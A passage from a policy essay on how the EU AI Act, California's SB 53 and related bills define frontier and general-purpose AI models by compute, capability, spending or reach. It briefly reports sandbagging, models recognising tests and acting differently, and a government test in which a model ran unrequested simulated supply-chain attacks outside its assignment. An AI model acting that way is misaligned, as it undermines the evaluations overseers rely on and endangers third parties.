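To avoid such errors, the regulator would have to specify how to prompt the model, how many times to run each test and which tools to provide. For programming tasks, the study suggests at least a command line, Python and a file editor. The ranking barely changed when the team removed any one benchmark, which suggests that the exact choice of tests matters less than one might expect, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if someone ran the tests badly.

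Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the leading models once those models answer nearly every question correctly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark when the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score, and they suspected that HumanEval had already reached the point of no longer separating leading models by May 2025. They recommended updating the tests and thresholds every six months.

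A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty. The study recommended adding part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A legislature that had written this benchmark into a statute would have had to amend the statute to remove it.

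A company could try to stay out of the category by making its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers look at the same scores. They add that if a regulator gets much better performance from the model with the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when the company keeps the model for its own use, and it doesn't help if the model itself recognises a test and behaves differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

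The lower EU tier also has a measurement problem, because the Act does not specify how general a general-purpose model must be. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models in four broad cognitive domains, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combining the results into one generality score. This would measure generality more directly than the Commission's 10^23 test, but the choice of domains could decide disputed cases.

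*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU AI Act leaves open whether generality within a single field is enough, and that ESM3, a model for proteins, meets many of the criteria for systemic risk. A capability score based on comprehension and reasoning would probably exclude ESM3, whatever it could do with proteins. The people who chose which domains to test would then be deciding whether the law covers models that are general only within one field.

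### When a developer learns the answer

Unlike compute, capability usually can't be measured until after training. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a capability definition suits rules that apply between the end of training and release. Such a definition would work for SB 53's release reports, but it would apply too late for a duty to protect the model from theft during training.

A worse problem, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is that a company has a reason not to test its model for danger if finding it would bring the company under the law. This would be especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. Legislators could remove much of the incentive by requiring certain developers to run the tests, but they would then need another way to identify those developers,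 such as compute or company size.

The Institute for Law & AI describes another possibility, regulating models that officials do not yet understand. A model would leave the frontier category once officials knew its capabilities and risks well enough. American law treats chemicals similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and nobody may make an unlisted one without a licence. Defining frontier models this way fits the original concern about unpredictable models, but someone would still have to decide how much knowledge is enough, and a familiar model may still be dangerous.

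### Capability thresholds that companies set themselves

SB 53 avoids most of these problems by having companies set the capability thresholds. The law uses compute to determine which models it covers, and section 22757.12(a)(2) then requires a large frontier developer to define its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and explain them in its framework.

OpenAI applied a capability threshold to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", a cybersecurity level in its own Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at that level. The company began releasing Astra two days later and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported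 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

No statutory category depended on this decision. California's category depends on Astra's training compute and OpenAI's revenue. The company's chief financial officer put annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, so OpenAI was well above the revenue threshold. In the EU, test results can bring a model into the upper tier, but Article 51 does not include a company's own rating among the grounds.

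The rating could still have legal effects, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If the framework attaches safeguards to a level, the developer must apply them when a model reaches that level. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so it can reduce its obligations by setting them higher.

Astra also illustrates how much a capability result depends on the version tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examined it before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so its rate might well have been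 lower. A statute based on capability would have to specify whether the filtered or the unfiltered model counts, as Executive Order 14110 did when it disregarded safeguards.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers company-defined thresholds inadequate. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and objects that no law requires their safety practices to be adequate. SB 53 does not prevent such retreats, but it makes them easier to see by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days.

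### Defining the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main subject of the law. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would then apply to the company's activities, including its work on small models.

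They mainly argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models, each far below a compute threshold, as one system. Or its most capable model might lack dangerous knowledge of biology that a weaker one has, so that the risk arises only when the company uses them together.

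Some supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models compare AI developers with banks. American regulators often supervise a bank as an institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison works well for a chatbot that its developer updates and monitors. An open-weight model is more like a drug, since the developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

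Regulating the company would also reduce arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so developers must decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and sooner if it makes a major decision between reports.

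A spending threshold still requires a definition of which spending counts. The sample text covers work on models that are trained on broad data, intended for a wide range of tasks, and meant to show "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". OpenAI would struggle to deny that this describes its research. A carmaker that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI for driving and a voice assistant would find it much harder to decide which projects count.

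A company might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 does this by counting affiliates' revenue. They have more trouble with the objection that small companies could train dangerous models. If capabilities such as help with biological weapons spread to developers well behind the leaders, a company-based law might not be adequate, and they admit they have no very good answer for the models it would not cover. They argue that the leaders would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules.

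SB 53's revenue threshold has the same gap and is less closely connected to AI. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the "large frontier developer" category is meant to reach "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't show what the company's models can do, since revenue can double when more people subscribe to the same chatbot.

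### How the California working group compared the options

Newsom's working group compared four kinds of threshold in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). For each, it considered when a developer can know whether it is above the threshold, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement.

| Threshold based on | Example | When the answer is available | Main difficulty |
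|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees or revenue | Before a project starts | Small companies can build influential models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Compute is a weak predictor of risk and needs frequent updates |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | There is little agreement on which evaluations to trust |
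| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know who uses them |

The group advised legislators to start from the purpose of the law. A headcount or revenue threshold suits a law meant to spare start-ups, evaluation results suit one meant to prevent misuse, and the number of users suits one meant to limit disruption to society. A Joint Research Centre study develops this last idea by proposing a way to measure a model's reach, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Measuring reach can identify models whose faults would affect millions of people, but it could miss a dangerous model with few users.

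The working group considered general measures of company size mostly unsuitable. It gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model, and noted that even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by headcount. Such measures might also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal largely avoids this problem because it counts only spending on advanced AI. But it could still miss a company like DeepSeek, since a company that trains models efficiently needs to spend less.

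One advantage of capability over compute is that outsiders can rerun a test on a model they can access, but can seldom check its training compute. The group thought this important because an earlier New York law on AI had shown that rules may achieve little when companies alone decide whether they are covered. The group called thresholds based on evaluations and impact promising but not yet practical. It wanted officials to be able to replace whatever measure a law uses, as well as adjust its threshold.

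### Combining the tests

A law that requires a model or company to meet two tests covers fewer cases than it would with either test alone, and it covers more if meeting one is enough. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, while a model needs to meet only one of the EU's tests to enter its upper tier.

In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) recommended compute as the first filter, with capability evaluations as a complement, as well as exemptions and different levels of duty. They also preferred combining compute thresholds with other measures over using thresholds based on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a different combination, in which a company that trains one model above 10^26 operations has all its risky activities covered by the law. SB 53 was close to this in July 2025,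 before the legislature confined most duties to frontier models.

Suppose a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI has two models, a large one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a small one trained with 8 × 10^24. A start-up that spends $50 million has a small model as capable as the company's small one.

| Model | Above 10^26 operations? | Developer spends over $1 billion? | As capable as last year's leading model? |
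|---|---|---|---|
| The large company's biggest model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The large company's small model | No | Yes | Yes |
| The start-up's small model | No | No | Yes |

A spending test would cover the large company's small model, and both tests are simple enough to apply before training. Only a capability test would cover the start-up's model, and only after someone had run the test. The practical question is therefore how to find such models without making every start-up pay for elaborate testing.

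One answer, from Hobbhahn and colleagues, is to begin with a test that most developers already run. In their illustration, a model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and only models that also do well on the next tests go on to the expensive programming tasks. In their data, the first step would have ruled out 19 of the 33 models without losing any of the nine that matched GPT-4o. It would also have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, because of the faulty run.

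Someone would have to choose these tests, investigate doubtful results and replace the tests as models improve. The Commission can evaluate models itself and add benchmarks to the Act's criteria. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature would have to enact them.

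## Are the definitions now settled?

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is still 10^25 operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is still 10^26. Both figures can change, and the laws differ greatly in who may change them. Outside the statutes, people still use "frontier" and "general-purpose" in several senses, and few other governments have adopted a numerical threshold.

### Who can change a definition

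The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also use delegated acts to update the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model.

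The Commission is supposed to use this power when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Article 51(3) mentions two possible causes, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary developers can then pass the old threshold. The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026, when the official text still gave 10^25. The lower tier's figure of 10^23 is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

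California considered giving officials a similar power but decided against it. Under SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, while the $100 million cost test stayed in the statute. SB 53 at first gave the power to the Attorney General. According to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Attorney General's regulations would have defined "large developer" from 1 January 2027. The committee wrote in one place that the Attorney General could adopt such a definition and in another that the Attorney General had to. In practice, the 10^26 test would have applied until the Attorney General adopted a regulation.

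In its strongest version, this power would have let the Attorney General replace compute with a different measure, such as a model's capabilities or a developer's financial resources. That would have met the California working group's request for a way to change the measure as well as the number. But the Attorney General could not have used the power to cover developers that had fewer resources or were significantly behind the frontier, such as a start-up with a small, dangerous model. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to propose a remedy to the legislature and wait for a new law.

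Legislators removed the power in September. The committee's analysis that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Senator Wiener told a hearing that the Department of Technology would instead send the legislature an annual report recommending changes, according to a CalMatters transcript.

The legislature did allow some agency rulemaking. In AGORA's copy of the enacted law, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal scheme instead of California's. But only the legislature can change which companies must report.

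Officials also lost some of the evidence they would need to revise the definitions. The July amendments would have required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for dangerous capability, but the enacted list of reportable incidents does not include this.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave no agency power over the definition, as the committee noted in its July analysis. Yet New York's is the only one of these enacted definitions that has changed so far. The legislature replaced it by passing another statute in March 2026, about three months after the governor signed the first. It did so to match California, so the change is little evidence of how quickly a legislature would respond to new technology.

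| Law or bill | Who could change the definition | What they could change | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, benchmarks and designation criteria | Threshold unchanged in the text of July 2026 |
| SB 1047 | A state agency | The compute thresholds | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General | The test for a large developer, but not to add smaller or less advanced ones | Removed in September 2025 |
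| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Anything | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | The legislature | Anything | Replaced in March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The compute threshold, upwards only | Not enacted |

### California's yearly recommendations

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and gives no end date. The department must consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, as well as the three tests of usability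 described earlier, which it repeats on its page about the law.

A recommendation has no legal effect until the legislature acts on it. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that September as an ordinary California statute, it would take effect in January 2028. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a given capability will by then need only a third of the compute it needed when the department reported. The department could allow for this by recommending a threshold suited to the following year, but it would have to forecast the improvement.

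SB 53 also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition that Congress or a federal agency adopts, to the extent that this is consistent with the purposes of California's law. The FRONTIER Act's model definition is almost the same as California's, so the obvious change would be to the company test, where the federal bill counts AI spending as well as revenue. If the Under Secretary later raised the federal compute threshold, the department would have to consider recommending the same increase, though the legislature could refuse it.

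The department's task specifies that "frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier. The number in SB 53 therefore stands in for the leading edge, one of the two meanings "frontier" had in 2023. The other meaning, a level of danger, appears only in the findings, where the legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day need their own law.

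These instructions could lead the department to very different recommendations. GPT-5 was the best model available when OpenAI released it, but by one estimate it fell below 10^26 operations. To cover models like it, the department would have to recommend a lower threshold or a test that does not depend on compute. But leading developers are expected to train with much more compute over the next few years. If dozens of companies pass 10^26, most of their models will not be at the frontier, and the department could reasonably recommend a higher threshold. Raising the threshold would end the duties for some models that are no less dangerous than before.

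The EU has the same difficulty, since the Commission's power also refers to the state of the art. The FRONTIER Act would instead require its Under Secretary to match the threshold to the models that present catastrophic risk. If the bill passes, California's department will have to reconcile a federal threshold based on danger with its own instruction to follow the most advanced models. The two meanings of "frontier" would then produce different thresholds for the first time.

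### How people use the terms outside the statutes

The statutes do not seem to have settled what "frontier" means, since even the committee that examined SB 53 did not use the word in its statutory sense. In its September analysis, the committee called DeepSeek's R1 a frontier model, although R1 fell far below the threshold. It opened its July analysis by using "frontier" and "foundation" interchangeably for the largest and most powerful AI systems, but under the enacted law most foundation models are not frontier models.

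The July analysis also gets the unit wrong. It describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, which is a speed, while the bill counted the total operations used in training. An Nvidia A100 chip performs about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so a speed of 10^26 would take more than 300 billion chips, and no company would have met that test. The mistake had no legal effect because the bill itself was correct, but it suggests that legislators could agree on the number without all understanding what it measured.

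Developers were already sorting their models by capability before SB 53 passed. The committee quotes two examples from 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for its "critical capability level" in cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation that o3 and o4-mini were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed the company's "high" risk threshold. Yet by outside estimates, o4-mini took less than 10^25 operations to train, too few to meet California's definition of a frontier model.

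SB 53 leaves this practice in place, because large developers still set their own capability thresholds for the models it covers. A company can therefore use compute to decide whether it has legal duties and use capability to decide what its models need, without making the two agree. Both examples predate the law, so they cannot show whether companies have changed their vocabulary since.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) compares places that have influence in AI policy but no frontier developer, and it uses the threshold in California's SB 53 to apply the second condition. A place qualified only if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold. France and Canada were close cases, since Mistral AI and Cohere both release general-purpose models, but third-party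 estimates put these models below 10^26 operations.

In this small example of a statutory meaning spreading, a Californian definition determined the sample for a study that excludes American law. But Schwab and colleagues also describe frontier AI as models "at or near the state of the art", which is a different test. They needed the number to draw up a list of countries, and used the looser meaning to explain the idea. The opening section described this kind of movement between strict and loose versions of a term as the mark of a boundary object.

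Their wording also suggests how compute could replace the question it was meant to help answer, which is which models are dangerous. They call the 10^26 line a "capability threshold", and their coding scheme classifies a definition as capability-based if a model qualifies by exceeding an amount of training compute. As o4-mini showed, compute and capability can lead to opposite classifications of the same model. If careful researchers start to treat the two as equivalent, the dispute over which models are dangerous may fade because people have stopped asking about danger separately, as happened with the air tyre and vibration. One paper is not enough to show that this is happening.

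### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI. The sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts and found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. They used AI models to help extract the provisions and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

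They compared definitions along six dimensions:

- large scale, in parameters or compute;
- the ability to perform a variety of tasks;
- training on vast unlabelled data;
- use as a foundation for other AI systems;
- advanced performance;
- potentially high impact, through market reach and risk.

Only the EU's definitions covered all six dimensions. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to their method, because they drew the dimensions partly from the EU Act. Australia's definitions covered five. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan each had only one definition, which covered none because it described "generative AI" by what it produces, such as text or images.

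Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition, for a total of 52. More than two-thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, although that is what "general-purpose" ordinarily means. The most common element, training on unlabelled data, appeared in 22. In fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions, a model is covered if it fits a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a numerical trigger and let officials designate a model.

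Compute thresholds have therefore not become the usual way to define these models outside the United States and the EU. The sample does not represent the world, and many of its governments have less reason to use such a threshold because no company in their territory trains models that large. They still regulate products built on those models, and most use wording that a company must interpret rather than a number it can calculate.

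Schwab and colleagues conclude that definitions are most common where they matter least. Only five of the 20 binding instruments in their collection (25%) defined general-purpose AI or a similar class, compared with 37 of the 81 non-binding instruments and proposals (46%, calculated by subtraction). They describe this as a pattern in precision, but a definition can be imprecise. If a strategy document defines generative AI as technology that creates content, a developer can't tell from that definition whether a particular model is covered.

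In 2022, The Future Society, a policy organisation, found no common definition of general-purpose AI systems in the scientific literature. A year later it reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions and found that they mixed up foundation models, generative AI and general-purpose systems. Schwab and colleagues also found little shared understanding in the legal and policy texts of 2026. The reviews covered different documents, so they can't be used to measure a trend, but the terms evidently still had no common meaning elsewhere after two years of the EU Act.

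### The unsettled word "model"

All these definitions depend on the word "model", which has no settled definition either. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and 37 academic papers, selected from 896 they screened. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and only 43 of "AI model", including related terms for each and counting some definitions twice. Many of the definitions of a model described it only by its relation to a system. Most of the regulatory and standards definitions came from a few sources, above all documents from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Repeated borrowing had made the wording more uniform but had not clarified the boundary between a model and a system.

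Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction can decide who is responsible for harm. In a Chinese case they describe, a court held the developers of the chat application AlienChat, rather than the developer of the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because components of the application had elicited it.

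SB 53 blurs the distinction between an AI model and the finished AI system. It defines a model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system.

The difference will not matter for most developers, but it could for a product that combines several models. Suppose a company trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations for quick questions and another with 5 × 10^25 for difficult ones, and a chatbot sends each question to one of the two. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, these are two models and neither reaches 10^26. If the whole chatbot counts as one "machine-based system", the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A court would probably follow the ordinary meaning of "model" and count them separately, since SB 53 refers elsewhere to model weights and to combining a model with other software.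 Still, the 10^26 threshold does not itself settle which operations a developer must add up.

The same uncertainty is common elsewhere. About half of the 52 definitions in the study of twenty jurisdictions describe a model. Eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model, and another eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU separates models from systems in binding law.

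### One model, two classifications

The differences between the EU and American state definitions affect models like Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The table assumes that each model is a general-purpose language model whose developer has not trained a larger one.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | California, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
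| 5 × 10^22 | No presumption that it is general-purpose | Not a frontier model |
| 10^24 | Presumption that it is general-purpose | Not a frontier model |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model |

A company that released a new model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have the full duties of the upper tier in the EU and none under SB 53 in California, whatever the company's size. Heim and Koessler estimated a price of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, so the main training run would cost around $27 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the EU's upper tier has no revenue test that would exempt it.

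In 2025 this mismatch affected nearly every model on Epoch AI's list, since only two of the 33 were estimated to exceed the American threshold. The overlap should grow as training runs get larger. On Kumar and Manning's central forecasts, about half of the models above the EU's threshold at the end of 2028 will also be above the American one.

The EU and California define different terms, so their definitions do not strictly contradict each other. A model can have "systemic risk" under the EU's law without being a "frontier model" under California's. The harms also differ. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared incident rules and found no direct European counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". Problems arise when people treat the upper categories as the same group of models. For example, a company might assume that its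 Californian classification also determines its status in Europe.

Companies may not push very hard to remove the mismatch. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI rules are easier to satisfy separately in each jurisdiction than data-protection rules were. European privacy law led companies to rebuild how they stored and processed data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker arrangement elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe. The argument is weaker for rules that require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to models, which would make separate versions expensive. But even a developer that uses one set of safeguards worldwide can keep two legal classifications at little cost.

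### Closure or local meaning?

The evidence so far favours the local-meaning hypothesis. The EU and the American states have set precise but different limits for their upper categories, most of the twenty jurisdictions use neither limit, and the committee that recommended California's definition continued to use "frontier" loosely. Pinch and Bijker measure a term's stability by how much explanation it needs. "Frontier AI" is still unstable by that measure, since Schwab and colleagues thought it necessary in 2026 to explain how it relates to general-purpose AI.

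The evidence for the closure hypothesis is stronger within the United States. California, New York and Illinois agree on what a frontier model is, Congress is considering nearly the same wording, and at least one group of researchers has used the definition's numerical threshold outside a legal context. This could be the start of a wider agreement. The evidence is also consistent with temporary closure, because California will reconsider the definition every January, though it may well keep the threshold each time.

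This assessment may change. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and Sun and colleagues stopped collecting regulatory documents in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed it. Neither comparative study examined how journalists, engineers or officials used "frontier" before and after the laws, which would test closure more directly.

Even if legislators agreed on the definitions, that would not mean every group's meaning had prevailed, as Klein and Kleinman's objection to the theory of closure suggests. The American statutes left out people who use "frontier" for a level of danger, wherever it appears, including biosecurity researchers worried about small, specialised models and the New York legislators who wanted to cover distilled ones. They also left out those who would classify a model by its use or its number of users. The EU partly accommodated this last group by letting the Commission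 consider a model's reach when designating it.

Governments with no frontier developer often start from a different concern. Eighteen of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected describe generative AI by its output and mention none of the six dimensions. An official dealing with cloned voices or fake sexual images needs to know what a product can make, and the number of operations used in training is of little help. Such a product may run on a model far below either threshold, so a government that copied the American definition would still need another one to cover these harms.
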